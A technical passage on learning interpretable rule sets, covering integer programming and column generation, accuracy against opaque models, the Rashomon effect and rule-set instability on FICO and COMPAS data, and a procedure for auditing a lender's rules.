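Mining can discard a good rule before anyone knows which other rules it would work well with. To avoid this, Dash and colleagues wrote the learning problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Lawless and colleagues later extended this formulation.

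For every possible rule k, let w_k be 1 if the model includes the rule and 0 if not. For every positive case i, let e_i be 1 if the model misses the case. Write c_k for the complexity of rule k, which is one plus its number of conditions. The program is:

minimise (sum of e_i over positive cases) + (sum, over negative cases, of w_k for every rule k that fires on the case)

subject to

- coverage: for every positive case i, e_i + (sum of w_k over the rules that fire on i) ≥ 1;
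- complexity: (sum of c_k · w_k over all rules) ≤ C;
- every w_k and e_i is 0 or 1.

The program minimises the Hamming loss, which adds one for each missed positive case and one for every rule that fires on a negative case, so a defaulter who meets two approval rules counts twice. The coverage constraint forces e_i to 1 when no chosen rule fires on positive case i. The designer sets the complexity bound C to limit how much there is to read. Each of the FICO model's two rules has c_k = 4, so the model fits within C = 8. The same program can also include constraints that limit differences in error rates between groups.

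### Column generation

For the FICO data, this program has 2^347 − 1 unknowns, too many to write down. Column generation works with a small part of the program and adds rules only when they could lower the loss. The name comes from the usual notation, in which each unknown has its own column of numbers. The procedure has five steps.

1. Start with a few rules or none, and allow fractional values, so that a model could include half a rule. This turns the problem into a linear program, which is much easier to solve.
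2. Solve it. The solution comes with a dual value for each constraint, which measures how much the loss would fall if that constraint were slightly looser.
3. Use the dual values to search for a missing rule that could lower the loss.
4. Add the rule and return to step 2. Stop when no such rule turns up or time runs out.
5. Require whole numbers again, and solve the integer program with only the rules generated so far.

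Step 3 depends on a rule's reduced cost. If μ_i is the dual value of the coverage constraint for positive case i, and λ is the dual value of the complexity bound, then

reduced cost of rule k = (number of negative cases on which k fires) − (sum of μ_i over positive cases on which k fires) + λ · c_k.

The first term is the harm the rule does. The second is the benefit of covering positive cases, and a case that other rules already cover well has a low μ_i. The third penalizes complexity, since a new rule uses up part of the limit C. Suppose a rule with three conditions fires on 40 defaulters and on good borrowers whose dual values add up to 70, and λ is 5. Its reduced cost is 40 − 70 + 5 · 4 = −10. Because this is negative, adding the rule could lower the loss.

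### A worked example with four cases

Lawless and colleagues give a tiny dataset with two conditions.

| Case | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | negative |

The model starts with no rules and a bound C that is too large to matter, say 10. It misses all three positive cases, so each has μ_i = 1, and λ is 0. The rule "condition 1" fires on cases 1 and 2 and on no negative case, so its reduced cost is 0 − (1 + 1) + 0 = −2. The rule "condition 2" fires only on case 3 and has a reduced cost of −1. A rule with both conditions never fires on these data, so its reduced cost is 0. The search returns "condition 1".

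| Round | μ for cases 1, 2, 3 | Reduced cost of "condition 1" | Reduced cost of "condition 2" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | −2 | −1 | add "condition 1" |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −1 | add "condition 2" |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | stop |

In the second round, cases 1 and 2 are already covered, so only covering case 3 has value. The final model is "condition 1 OR condition 2", with a loss of zero and a complexity of 4.

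With C = 2, the complexity bound would allow only one rule. The bound's dual value could then be λ = 0.5, and the reduced cost of "condition 2" in the second round would be −1 + 0.5 · 2 = 0. The rule would still be useful, but not enough to replace the first one.

Lawless and colleagues included this example because the procedure can get stuck on it. Solvers usually add their own constraint that no w_k may exceed 1. In the second round, this constraint can take a dual value of −2 while the other dual values stay the same. The search doesn't account for this constraint, so it returns "condition 1" again, and the procedure never reaches "condition 2". They fixed this by removing the upper limit on w_k while generating rules. The model could then include the same rule more than once, but they never saw that happen in an optimal solution.

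### Why finding the next rule is hard

With only two conditions, anyone can check every possible rule, but with hundreds, finding the rule with the lowest reduced cost requires solving another integer program, called the pricing problem. It has one variable for each condition (whether the rule includes it) and one for each case (whether the rule fires on it). Its constraints ensure that the rule fires on exactly the cases that meet all its conditions, and limit how many conditions it can have.

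Lawless and colleagues prove that the pricing problem is NP-hard by showing that it can encode vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network such that every link has at least one end in the set. Each point becomes a condition, and each link becomes a negative case that fails only the two conditions at its ends. There are no positive cases. A rule avoids a negative case only if it includes at least one of those two conditions. The proof sets λ so low that the penalty for including every condition is smaller than the penalty for firing on a single negative case. The best rule therefore avoids all the negative cases with as few conditions as possible, and those conditions form the smallest vertex cover. A fast method for pricing would thus solve every vertex cover problem quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

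Lawless and colleagues stop the solver after a time limit, for example 45 seconds per search and 300 seconds in total, because any rule with a negative reduced cost is useful, even if a better one exists. If the solver finds none in time, a faster heuristic takes over. It keeps the 50 best rules with one condition, extends them to two conditions, keeps the 20 best of those, and continues up to five conditions. The heuristic can skip many extensions because a longer rule never covers more cases than the shorter rule it came from. If the total value of the positive cases a rule covers is less than the complexity penalty for a longer version, no extension can have a negative reduced cost. For the largest datasets, the method also searches for rules using a random sample of about 2,000 rows.

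### Hamming loss or plain error

A bank cares about how many applicants the model misclassifies, not how many rules fire on each one. But minimising plain error requires an extra variable for every negative case and a constraint for every rule that fires on it, so each newly generated rule adds constraints. The Hamming loss avoids these extra variables and constraints because each rule adds a fixed amount to the loss for the negative cases on which it fires.

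In theory, this shortcut can lead to arbitrarily many times more errors than necessary. Lawless and colleagues prove this with several constructions. One has 56 positive cases, two negative cases and 56 candidate rules, each of which fires on a different positive case and both negative ones. A model with all 56 rules makes only two errors. But each rule lowers the Hamming loss by one for the positive case it catches and raises it by two for the negative cases, so the model that minimizes Hamming loss has no rules and makes 56 errors. Larger versions of the construction make the ratio arbitrarily large.

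The construction needs a huge number of overlapping rules, which a complexity bound prevents. Suppose the model with the fewest errors has m rules and makes E errors. Hamming loss counts each of its false positives at most m times, so its Hamming loss is at most m · E. The lowest possible Hamming loss is therefore also at most m · E, and a model never makes more errors than its Hamming loss. So minimising Hamming loss gives at most m times the minimum number of training errors, or twice the minimum if the best model has two rules.

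The measured differences between the two versions of the program are much smaller. Lawless and colleagues gave both the same candidate rules, taken from random forests, and compared the two versions on 100 random splits of each dataset.

| Dataset | Time, Hamming | Time, plain error | Test accuracy, Hamming | Test accuracy, plain error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 1.9 s | 278.5 s | 82.8% | 82.8% |
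| Bank marketing | 0.7 s | 165.6 s | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| FICO | 6.2 s | 214.2 s | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Heart disease | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 81.8% | 82.6% |

Heart disease had the largest gap in test accuracy among the 15 datasets, at 0.8 percentage points. On the big datasets, the plain-error version often seems to have reached its time limit of 300 seconds. On the adult data it even made slightly more training errors than the Hamming version, so it cannot have found its optimum. The test therefore shows that Hamming loss gives equally good models in the time available. It is unknown how good the true plain-error optimum would be on those datasets.

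Lawless and colleagues also recover some of the difference with little extra computation. Their solver finds many rule sets while minimizing Hamming loss, and they choose the one that misclassifies the fewest examples.

### A neural network that is also a rule set

Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, replaced the search through rules with the training of a small network. Each unit in its first layer stands for a rule, and a single output unit joins the rules with OR. A rule unit with weights v_j on the conditions x_j computes

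y = (sum of v_j · x_j) − (sum of the positive v_j) + 1

and fires only if y = 1. For weights of 2 on a, −0.5 on b and 0 on c, this gives y = 2a − 0.5b − 1. The result is 1 when a holds and b fails, and less than 1 in every other case, so the unit is the rule "a AND NOT b". A weight's sign determines whether the rule uses a condition or its negation, and its size makes no difference to the prediction.

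Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope to guide these steps, so the algorithm uses an approximate one. A penalty on the number of rules and conditions pushes unneeded weights to exactly zero. Qiao and colleagues trained the two layers in turn, first improving the rules and then choosing among them. The finished network translates exactly into a rule set, so the rules are not a post hoc explanation of an opaque model. But training can settle on a mediocre solution, and it doesn't show how much better another rule set might be. The same is true of covering and simulated annealing.

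### Proving that no better rule set exists

Column generation can provide such an indication. Let z be the loss of the last linear program and r the lowest reduced cost of any missing rule. If r is zero or more, no missing rule can improve the linear program. Since fractional models include all whole-number models, no rule set within the bound C can have a loss below z. If r is negative, a missing rule could still lower the loss by up to −r. Every rule has a complexity of at least 2, so at most C/2 rules fit in the model, and the lowest possible loss is at least

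z + (C/2) · r, rounded up.

Suppose C = 15, z = 160.3 and r = −0.1. Then every rule set has a loss of at least 159.55, and therefore at least 160, because losses are whole numbers. If the algorithm has found a rule set with a loss of 161, that loss is at most 1 above the minimum. But if the solver runs out of time and can only establish that r is at least −15, the bound falls to 48, which is too low to be useful. A useful bound therefore requires solving the pricing problem, or coming close, and this becomes too slow as the data grow.

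| Size class | Examples (rows, conditions) | What column generation can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Small: under about 2,000 rows | transfusion (748, 69); tic-tac-toe (958, 55) | best or nearly best |
| Medium: more rows, but at most a few hundred conditions | FICO (9,871, 347); adult (48,842, 249) | usually no useful bound |
| Large: many thousands of rows and more conditions still | gas sensors (13,910, 2,690); musk (6,598, 3,414) | no useful bound |

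On the transfusion data with C = 15, Lawless and colleagues could certify a gap of at most 0.7%. Dash and colleagues count the mushroom data, with 8,124 rows, as small enough for the full method, while the later paper calls them medium, so the size classes are only approximate. The FICO data are too large for useful proofs, so there is no evidence that the prize-winning model is the best of its size. Even a complete proof would show only that a model has the lowest Hamming loss on the training data for one choice of thresholds and one value of C.

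Methods based on SAT solvers can prove optimality on larger datasets, but for a different problem, finding the smallest decision set that makes no training errors. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues, 2021) first lists the shortest rules that fire on at least one case of a class and on no case of the other class. An integer program then picks the smallest selection of these rules that covers every case of that class.

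In their example, a friend accepted two past invitations to go out, both on warm weekends, and refused two others, one on a warm weekday and one on a cold weekend. The single rule "weekend AND warm" is enough to describe "yes". No single condition covers both refusals, so the smallest set for "no" needs two rules, such as "weekday" and "cold".

Within 30 minutes per dataset, the method found a decision set and proved it was the smallest possible for 802 of 1,065 datasets, which ranged from 14 to 67,557 rows. The best earlier method did this for 578. Much of the speed comes from skipping rules that cover the same cases as a rule already on the list, which cut the longest list from 326,399 rules to 8,865. Minimising the number of conditions also gave smaller models, with 62.2 conditions on average, compared with 116.2 for an earlier method that minimised only the number of rules.

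These proofs are of limited use for credit data. If two applicants have identical records and only one repaid, no rule set can classify both correctly, so the method first removes as few rows as it can to make the table consistent. It must then fit all the remaining rows, including those of people who defaulted through bad luck that no credit report could have shown. Some of the smallest perfect models had thousands of conditions. Ignatiev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that perfect decision sets were more accurate on new cases than smaller, imperfect ones, but that seems unlikely to hold for loans, where even a random forest is wrong about more than a quarter of applicants.

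*Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl, 2026) presents a newer integer program that allows training errors and minimises plain classification error directly. The program fixes the number of rules in advance. Its main variables are yes/no choices about whether each condition belongs to each rule, and a small penalty per condition keeps the rules short. With 130 conditions and 20 rules, this takes 2,600 such variables, whereas listing every possible rule would take 2^130. But the solver can process the same rule set repeatedly with its rules in a different order, and 20 rules can be ordered in more than 10^18 ways.

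If the solver finishes, it returns the best possible rule set for the chosen number of rules and penalty per condition. On nine smaller datasets, with 435 to 8,124 rows, the method matched or beat the accuracy of all four methods that Pammer and colleagues compared it with. They don't report how close the solver came to proving its rule set optimal on any of these datasets, and they name scalability as the main limitation.

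This problem appears on the adult dataset, which has over 48,000 rows. After 15 minutes, the exact solver's test accuracy was 76.07%, the same as predicting the more common class for everyone. After two hours, it was 80.28%. When the solver started from the rules found by RIPPER, a covering algorithm from 1995, it reached 84.75% in five minutes and 85.17% in two hours. Forbidding a random 70% of the conditions that RIPPER had left out of each rule raised accuracy to 85.52%, more than a percentage point above RIPPER itself.

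## Accuracy, and the many rule sets that fit equally well

A bank that replaces an opaque model with a rule set may make more wrong decisions. How many more depends mostly on the data and on the model it replaces.

### A comparison from 2023

Lawless and colleagues tested their column generation method on 16 datasets against RIPPER, CART, a random forest and several other methods. They split each dataset into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set (ten-fold cross-validation). The table shows average test accuracy on seven of the datasets, with complexity in brackets.

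| Dataset | Rule set | RIPPER | CART | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 71.7% (13.3) | 71.8% (88.1) | 70.9% (155.0) | 73.1% |
| Heart disease | 78.9% (11.3) | 79.3% (16.0) | 81.6% (32.0) | 82.5% |
| Breast tumours | 94.0% (13.9) | 93.0% (16.8) | 93.3% (15.6) | 97.2% |
| Adult (census income) | 83.5% (88.0) | 83.6% (133.3) | 83.1% (95.9) | 84.7% |
| Telescope signals | 85.3% (93.0) | 84.5% (177.3) | 82.8% (125.5) | 86.6% |
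| Bank marketing | 90.0% (9.9) | 89.9% (56.4) | 89.1% (3.0) | 88.7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100.0% (32.0) | 98.2% (32.9) | 90.1% (67.2) | 98.8% |

The rule sets were more accurate than CART on 14 of the 16 datasets. Against RIPPER they won seven, lost eight and tied one, and never trailed by more than a percentage point. The forest was more accurate than the rule sets on 11 datasets, by up to 3.6 points. One of its two largest leads was on heart disease, where 3.6 points is about 11 of the 299 patients and the standard error of the rule sets' accuracy was 2.4 points.

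The forest's average lead was only 0.4 points, but it rises to about one point without musk, the dataset of chemical compounds. On musk, the forest scored 86.2%, well below the rule sets (95.6%) and even below a single CART tree (90.1%). The forest probably had poor settings, since it lost to a single tree. Lawless and colleagues gave each forest 100 trees and tuned only the minimum number of cases per leaf. They also trained every method on the binarised columns, although a forest can use the raw numbers.

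They also tested a support vector machine, which is also opaque, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted conditions. The best of these two models and the forest scored 1.8 points higher than the rule sets on average, and the rule sets beat all three on only three datasets. This comparison slightly favours the other models because it picks the best of them after the test.

Logistic regression had the highest score on heart disease, at 83.6%. It used the same yes/no conditions as the rule sets, so binarisation can't explain its lead. A more likely reason is that many small risks add up in heart disease, and a few short rules joined by OR can't sum them.

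### What extra complexity buys

Two of the other methods, which Su, Wei and colleagues introduced in 2016, produced much shorter rule sets. Comparing these with the longer rule sets shows roughly how much accuracy each extra line adds.

| Method | FICO: complexity | FICO: accuracy | Telescope: complexity | Telescope: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block coordinate descent | 4.8 | 70.9% | 9.0 | 80.3% |
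| Alternating minimisation | 8.7 | 71.2% | 11.5 | 80.7% |
| Column generation | 13.3 | 71.7% | 93.0 | 85.3% |
| RIPPER | 88.1 | 71.8% | 177.3 | 84.5% |

On the FICO data, a model with one or two rules comes within a point of the accuracy of one that fills a page. On the telescope data, rule sets short enough to read quickly make about 30% more errors than the long ones from column generation. A developer can't know in advance which kind of dataset they have, so it makes sense to train at several complexity limits and plot the results. When Lawless and colleagues did this, column generation gave the best trade-off on eight of the 16 datasets. It did not do so on musk, which has 3,414 conditions to choose from.

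### Rule models against the opaque models of 2026

Among opaque models for tables, boosted trees usually do better than random forests, and tabular foundation models now do better still. Boosting adds trees one at a time so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the remaining labels without further training.

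The benchmark *TabArena* rates models on a scale where a random forest with default settings scores 1,000. When it appeared in June 2025, a tuned neural network led with 1,569, followed by a tuned boosted-tree model at 1,532. By 31 October 2026, foundation models held the top ten places. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the best of them at 1,957 and the same kind of boosted-tree model at 1,410. The explainable boosting machine, a more readable model that adds up a separate curve for each column, scored 1,254.

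These are Elo ratings, as in chess. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that the difference between two ratings gives the expected chance that one model beats the other. On the usual Elo scale, the top model would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 98% of datasets. But a narrow win counts as much as a large one, so the ratings don't show how many more cases the better model gets right. For two-class problems, the benchmark also measures how well a model ranks cases from least to most likely positive, rather than how many it classifies correctly. A rule set would do badly on this measure even if its decisions were good, because it gives only two answers and can't rank cases that get the same one.

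Score gaps between opaque models are often small. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores over 49 datasets of 0.854 for TabPFN, a foundation model, and 0.828 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree model. The ranking can also change with the dataset. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), a newer TabPFN scored higher than XGBoost on heart disease (0.901 to 0.885) but lower on two large collections of intensive-care records, by 0.027 and 0.033.

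*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) has the most useful recent figures for small rule models because it reports plain accuracy, averaged over 30 datasets, some with many classes. The paper's own models use fuzzy rules, which can fire partially when a value is near a threshold.

| Model | Accuracy | Rules or leaves |
|---|---|---|
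| Random forest | 86.6% | – |
| Boosted trees | 85.6% | – |
| Fuzzy rules, largest version | 83.2% | 143 |
| Logistic regression | 81.1% | – |
| CART | 79.8% | 175 |
| NeuRules, a neural rule learner | 79.3% | 19 |
| Fuzzy rules, smallest version | 77.8% | 6 |

The two models short enough to read in one sitting trail the forest by 7.3 and 8.8 points, far more than in the 2023 comparison. The datasets explain much of the difference. CART trailed the forest by 6.9 points here and by 2.7 points on average in 2023, so this collection is harder for any single readable tree. Six rules are also too few to do well on a problem with ten classes.

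The gap varies widely between datasets. In *XNNTab* (2025), boosted trees beat a single tree by 1.5 points on one dataset and by 19 on another, on a score that weights all classes equally. Switching to a different readable model may help, but it is hard to know which one to choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven readable classifiers, none of them rule sets, on 79 two-class datasets and found no stable ranking. Dataset properties such as size or class balance didn't reliably predict which classifier would do best.

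On this evidence, a short rule model in 2026 loses roughly seven to nine points of accuracy across a broad mix of problems. On two-class credit and income data, such models trailed a forest by one or two points in 2023. Foundation models have probably widened that gap, but rule learners have improved too. Pammer and colleagues reached 85.5% on the census data, compared with 84.7% for the forest in the older comparison, though the two studies prepared the data differently.

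### What a point means in decisions

On the FICO data, the forest would misclassify about 2,690 of every 10,000 applicants and the rule sets about 2,830, a difference of 140, or 1.4 percentage points. A gap of 7.3 points would mean 730 more wrong decisions per 10,000.

The difference of 140 is a net figure, and the two models may disagree about many more people. Suppose they disagree about 1,000 applicants. Exactly one of them is right about each, so the forest is right about 570 and the rule set about 430. If the bank switched from the forest to the rule set, it would correct its mistakes about those 430 applicants and make new ones about the other 570.

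The figure also treats all mistakes alike. If the extra 140 errors are all refusals of people who would have repaid, the bank loses some interest and 140 households go without a loan. If they are all loans to people who default, the bank may lose thousands of dollars on each. The bank needs to know more than accuracy to decide whether the readable model is worth the extra errors.

### Why noisy data may allow simple models

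Nine different methods in the 2023 comparison scored between 70.9% and 73.1% on the FICO data. The statistician Leo Breiman called this kind of situation the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, define the Rashomon set for a class of models H and a margin ε as

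R_ε = all models h in H with L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε,

where L(h) is the share of cases that h misclassifies and h* is the best model in the class, or another reference model. If the best model is wrong on 30% of cases and ε is one point, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 31%.

Advocates of readable models use this idea to argue that such models often cost little accuracy. The argument has four steps.

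1. Loan repayment, reoffending and illness depend partly on events that no column records, so even the best model makes many mistakes.
2. This noise shrinks the differences between models, so more of them fall within the margin.
3. A large set of good models is likely to include a simple one.
4. A learning algorithm can find it.

The second step follows from simple arithmetic if the noise is evenly spread. Suppose chance reverses each label with probability ρ. A model that would be wrong on a share e of the clean labels is then wrong on

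(1 − ρ) · e + ρ · (1 − e) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · e

of the noisy ones. Take a complex model with a clean error of 2% and a simple one with 10%. If ρ is 25%, their errors become 26% and 30%. The gap falls from eight points to four, and a margin of five points now admits the simple model.

The third step is weaker. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, support it with work by Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr. They define the Rashomon ratio as the share of models in the whole class that belong to the Rashomon set, and treat a larger ratio as a sign that a simple and accurate model is more likely to exist. That is plausible, but a set can also be large because it contains thousands of minor variants of one complicated model. Noise also can't turn a bad simple model into a good one. If the simple model's clean error were 42%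 instead of 10%, it would still be 20 points behind after the noise.

The margin also depends on which models H contains. If H contains only rule sets, a large Rashomon set means that many rule sets are about as good as the best one, but all of them could be far worse than a forest. What counts as noise depends on the columns in the data. If a bank starts recording applicants' monthly income, some defaults that looked like bad luck may become predictable, though perhaps only with a complicated model.

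The 2023 results allow a rough check. On the five datasets where the forest was less than 80% accurate, which include FICO, the rule sets trailed the best of the forest, the support vector machine and logistic regression by 1.6 points on average. On the other 11, the average gap was 1.9 points. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is tiny, and low accuracy is only a crude sign of noise. On the Pima diabetes data, logistic regression (77.9%) beat both the forest (76.1%) and the rule sets (74.1%), so a model simpler than a forest did well there, but it wasn't a short OR-of-ANDs. Simple models can also be accurate on data without noise, such as tic-tac-toe, which eight rules classify perfectly.

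### Counting and sampling good rule sets

To study the Rashomon set directly, Ciaperoni and colleagues score each rule set S by

f(S) = (share of cases misclassified) + λ · (number of rules),

and collect every rule set with a score of at most θ. With λ = 0.1, their usual setting, an extra rule has to reduce errors by ten percentage points to pay for itself, so the score strongly favours short models. They start from a list of candidate rules that cover many rows. Even 30 candidates can form about a billion rule sets.

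Their exact algorithm avoids checking most of these rule sets. Adding a rule can fix missed positives but can never undo a false positive, so the share of false positives plus λ times the number of rules can only increase as rules are added. Suppose θ is 0.5, λ is 0.1, and two rules together produce false positives on 35% of all cases. The sum is 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55, which exceeds θ, so the algorithm discards the pair and every larger set containing it.

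For larger problems, they estimate the count. They pick a random group of candidate rules and keep only the rule sets that use, say, an odd number of rules from that group, which leaves about half of the Rashomon set. They repeat this with new groups, roughly halving the set each time, until few enough rule sets remain to list. If 351 remain after three rounds, the estimate is 351 · 2³ = 2,808. Picking one of the remaining rule sets at random gives every rule set in the Rashomon set a nearly equal chance of being chosen.

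| Dataset | Exact count | Estimate | Time for exact search | Time without discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 21 | 21 | 0.010 s | over 12 hours |
| Mushrooms | 15 | 15 | 0.006 s | 8.4 hours |
| Voting | 364 | 364 | 0.022 s | 8.3 hours |
| Credit | 2,807 | 2,810 | 0.068 s | 8.7 hours |

These results are good evidence that the algorithms are fast, but weak evidence about how many good rule sets exist. On the voting data, the cut-off θ allowed scores up to 0.8. A model with no rules predicts "no" for everyone and scores about 0.39, because about 39% of the cases are positive. The cut-off therefore admits rule sets that are worse than no rules at all, as it also does on the credit data. In a larger set that Ciaperoni and colleagues plot for COMPAS, accuracy runs from 56% to 65%. Always guessing the more common class would give about 55%, so the least accurate rule sets are hard to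 call near-optimal.

Sampling can still test claims about which columns matter. Ciaperoni and colleagues took a Rashomon set of 2,003 rule sets for COMPAS and measured how much each rule set's score worsened when they scrambled a column. Samples of 400 rule sets gave nearly the same range of importance for each column as the full set. Someone who looked at only one good rule set could easily mistake a column it happens to use for one that every good model needs.

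### One applicant, two verdicts

If many rule sets are about equally good, the choice between them can decide what happens to a person. Applicant A from the first section has 30 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of 72 and a revolving burden of 40%, and the two-rule FICO model predicts that A will repay. A different rule set, learned from the FICO data in the AI Explainability 360 tutorial, predicts "Bad" for anyone with more than 17 satisfactory accounts and an estimate of at most 72, which includes A. Both models are short and sensible, but A gets the loan only under the first.

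The same method can produce conflicting models from slightly different data. Lawless and colleagues trained on two splits of COMPAS with the same settings. The first rule set predicts that a defendant will reoffend if

1. score factor is true AND age ≤ 45; OR
2. score factor is true AND age > 45 AND the charge is not a misdemeanour AND priors ≥ 4 AND male.

The second predicts reoffending if

1. score factor is true AND female; OR
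2. score factor is true AND age is 25 to 45 AND priors ≥ 10 AND male.

"Score factor" is a yes/no column in the data, and "priors" counts earlier offences. The two rule sets performed almost identically on their own training and test data, but they share no rules. They make opposite predictions for two invented defendants, both with a score factor of true.

| Defendant | First rule set | Second rule set |
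|---|---|---|
| Man aged 30, 2 priors | will reoffend | will not reoffend |
| Woman aged 50, 2 priors | will not reoffend | will reoffend |

This can happen when two models are nearly tied. Suppose that, on 10,000 training cases, model A makes 3,300 errors and model B makes 3,304. If five cases that A got right and B got wrong are removed from the data, A still has 3,300 errors but B has 3,299. The learner then switches to B, even if the two models classify a thousand people differently. A search that stops at a time limit adds to the problem because it may return a different near-best model on each run.

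Mata and colleagues measured how often good models conflict by listing every decision list for COMPAS that had up to three rules, including the default, and came within a chosen margin of the best list. With a margin of one percentage point, 29% of cases got a different prediction from at least one good list than from the best one. A single good list could differ from the best on 11% of cases.

They also print a pair of lists with accuracies of 62.5% and 60.9%. In both, every rule before the default predicts "yes", so each is also a rule set. The first predicts reoffending for people with

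1. a juvenile felony AND a current felony charge; OR
2. no juvenile misdemeanours AND more than 3 priors.

The second predicts it for

1. men with a juvenile crime; OR
2. people aged 18 to 20 with no priors.

The first model predicts "yes" for a 35-year-old with five priors and no juvenile record, and "no" for a 19-year-old with no record at all. The second predicts the opposite in both cases. The two models disagree on 32.5% of cases, or 3,250 people in 10,000. Their accuracies imply that the first is right about roughly 1,700 of these people and the second about 1,550. If a court chose the first model because it is 1.6 points more accurate, the model would still be wrong about nearly half of the people on whom the two disagree.

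Different opaque models can also fit the same data almost equally well, and retraining one can change individual decisions. Conflicts between two rule sets are at least easy to see, because anyone can read the rules side by side.

### Proposed remedies

Training rule sets that stay the same when the data change slightly was an open problem in 2023, according to Lawless and colleagues. Some proposals make use of the many good models. If a lender can list or sample the good rule sets, it can check whether they agree about an applicant. By the figures of Mata and colleagues, all good lists would agree on 71% of the COMPAS cases, and a person could review the other 29%. Listing the good models is feasible when they are short. With a margin of 15 points, Mata and colleagues' algorithm found 23,354 lists in about 1,000 seconds, while an earlier method had found 40 after 6,000 seconds. Their experiments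 didn't test whether human reviewers would decide the disputed cases any better.

A lender can also choose among the good models for reasons other than accuracy. It could look for a rule set as accurate as the FICO model in which one more good account never turns an approval into a refusal. Ciaperoni and colleagues tried this kind of selection on COMPAS, adding a limit on unequal treatment. The best rule set in a random tenth of the Rashomon set scored nearly as well on new data as the best in the whole set. Selecting this way gives the lender a reason for its choice, but it still refuses applicants whom another good model would have accepted.

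Other proposals change the model itself. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compute each threshold in their larger fuzzy models many times on resampled data and take the median. They then replace the sharp cut with a gradual band that is wider where the resampled thresholds vary more. The models can also decline to choose a single class when the evidence is thin. The largest version named a single class for 74% of cases on average, and its answer, whether one class or several, included the true class 92% of the time. They prove that a small change in a person's data changes the model's output only slightly, but this does not show that the rules stay the same after a small change in the training data. A model with 143 fuzzy rules is also much harder to read than the FICO model.

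Pammer and colleagues forbid unused conditions partly to encourage more stable rules, but they report only accuracy for this step, so they don't show whether the method finds the same rules when the data change. Averaging many models, as a random forest does, reduces the influence of any one sample, but the combined model is too long to fit on a page.

A lender can also reduce reversals without a new algorithm by keeping its current rule set after each retraining unless the new one is clearly more accurate on fresh cases. The first choice of rule set would still be partly arbitrary, but the lender would no longer change an applicant's result by switching between rule sets that are about equally accurate on the latest data.

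## Auditing a rule set and tracing its errors

Before a lender puts a rule set to work, someone should check what each rule does, and to whom. An auditor needs the rules, a table of cases with known outcomes that the learning algorithm never saw, and access to someone who knows the field. The work can go in this order:

1. Run every rule on the held-back cases and record its coverage and precision.
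2. Record the same figures for the cases that only this rule covers.
3. Repeat both counts for each subgroup that matters.
4. Trace the errors to particular rules and conditions.
5. Search for reversals, useless rules and breaches of policy.
6. Show the rules to an expert who hasn't seen the figures.
7. Edit the rules, and count the decisions that each edit changes.

### Counting what each rule does

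Suppose a lender has three approval rules and 1,000 held-back applicants, of whom 500 repaid. The rules and all the numbers are invented.

- Low-debt rule: risk estimate ≥ 76 AND revolving burden ≤ 50%
- Long-record rule: satisfactory accounts ≥ 23 AND risk estimate ≥ 70
- Quiet-file rule: no credit enquiries in the past six months AND revolving burden ≤ 30%

A "short file" in the table is one whose oldest account is less than five years old.

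| Rule | Cases covered | Precision | Cases only this rule covers | Precision on those | Precision, short files | Precision, long files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-debt | 270 | 85% | 75 | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Long-record | 305 | 79% | 110 | 73% | 75% | 79% |
| Quiet-file | 185 | 65% | 60 | 33% | 49% | 78% |

Together the rules approve 475 applicants, of whom 350 repaid and 125 defaulted. They miss another 150 who repaid, so the model makes 275 errors.

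Of the 60 applicants who qualify for a loan only under the quiet-file rule, 40 defaulted. The rule's overall repayment rate is still 65%, compared with 50% for all applicants, because most of the good borrowers it covers also qualify under another rule. The last two columns suggest why the rule does badly on the applicants who depend on it. Someone with a short file may have no recent enquiries because they have hardly used credit, so a quiet file gives the lender little information about them.

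Figures for small subgroups are unreliable. If the long-record rule covers only 20 applicants with short files, its 75% is based on 15 people who repaid and five who didn't. An auditor should also split the table by sex, ethnic group or age, and a lender can limit differences in error rates between these groups during training.

### From an error to a rule

An auditor can trace a false positive to the rules that fired. If applicant A from the first section (30 accounts, an estimate of 72, a burden of 40%) gets a loan and defaults, the error comes from FICO rule 1, because rule 2 did not fire. One default doesn't make it a bad rule, since a rule with 80% precision is wrong about one in five of the applicants it accepts. The auditor has to collect all the defaulters the rule accepted and look for something they share, as with the short files.

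When a false negative occurs, no rule has fired, so the auditor looks for the nearest rule, the one with the fewest failed conditions. Suppose the lender had overridden the model and lent to applicant B (12 accounts, an estimate of 74, a burden of 20%), and B had repaid. B fails one condition in each FICO rule, falling 11 accounts short of rule 1 but only two points short of rule 2, which requires an estimate of at least 76. The auditor would therefore first suspect the threshold of 76.

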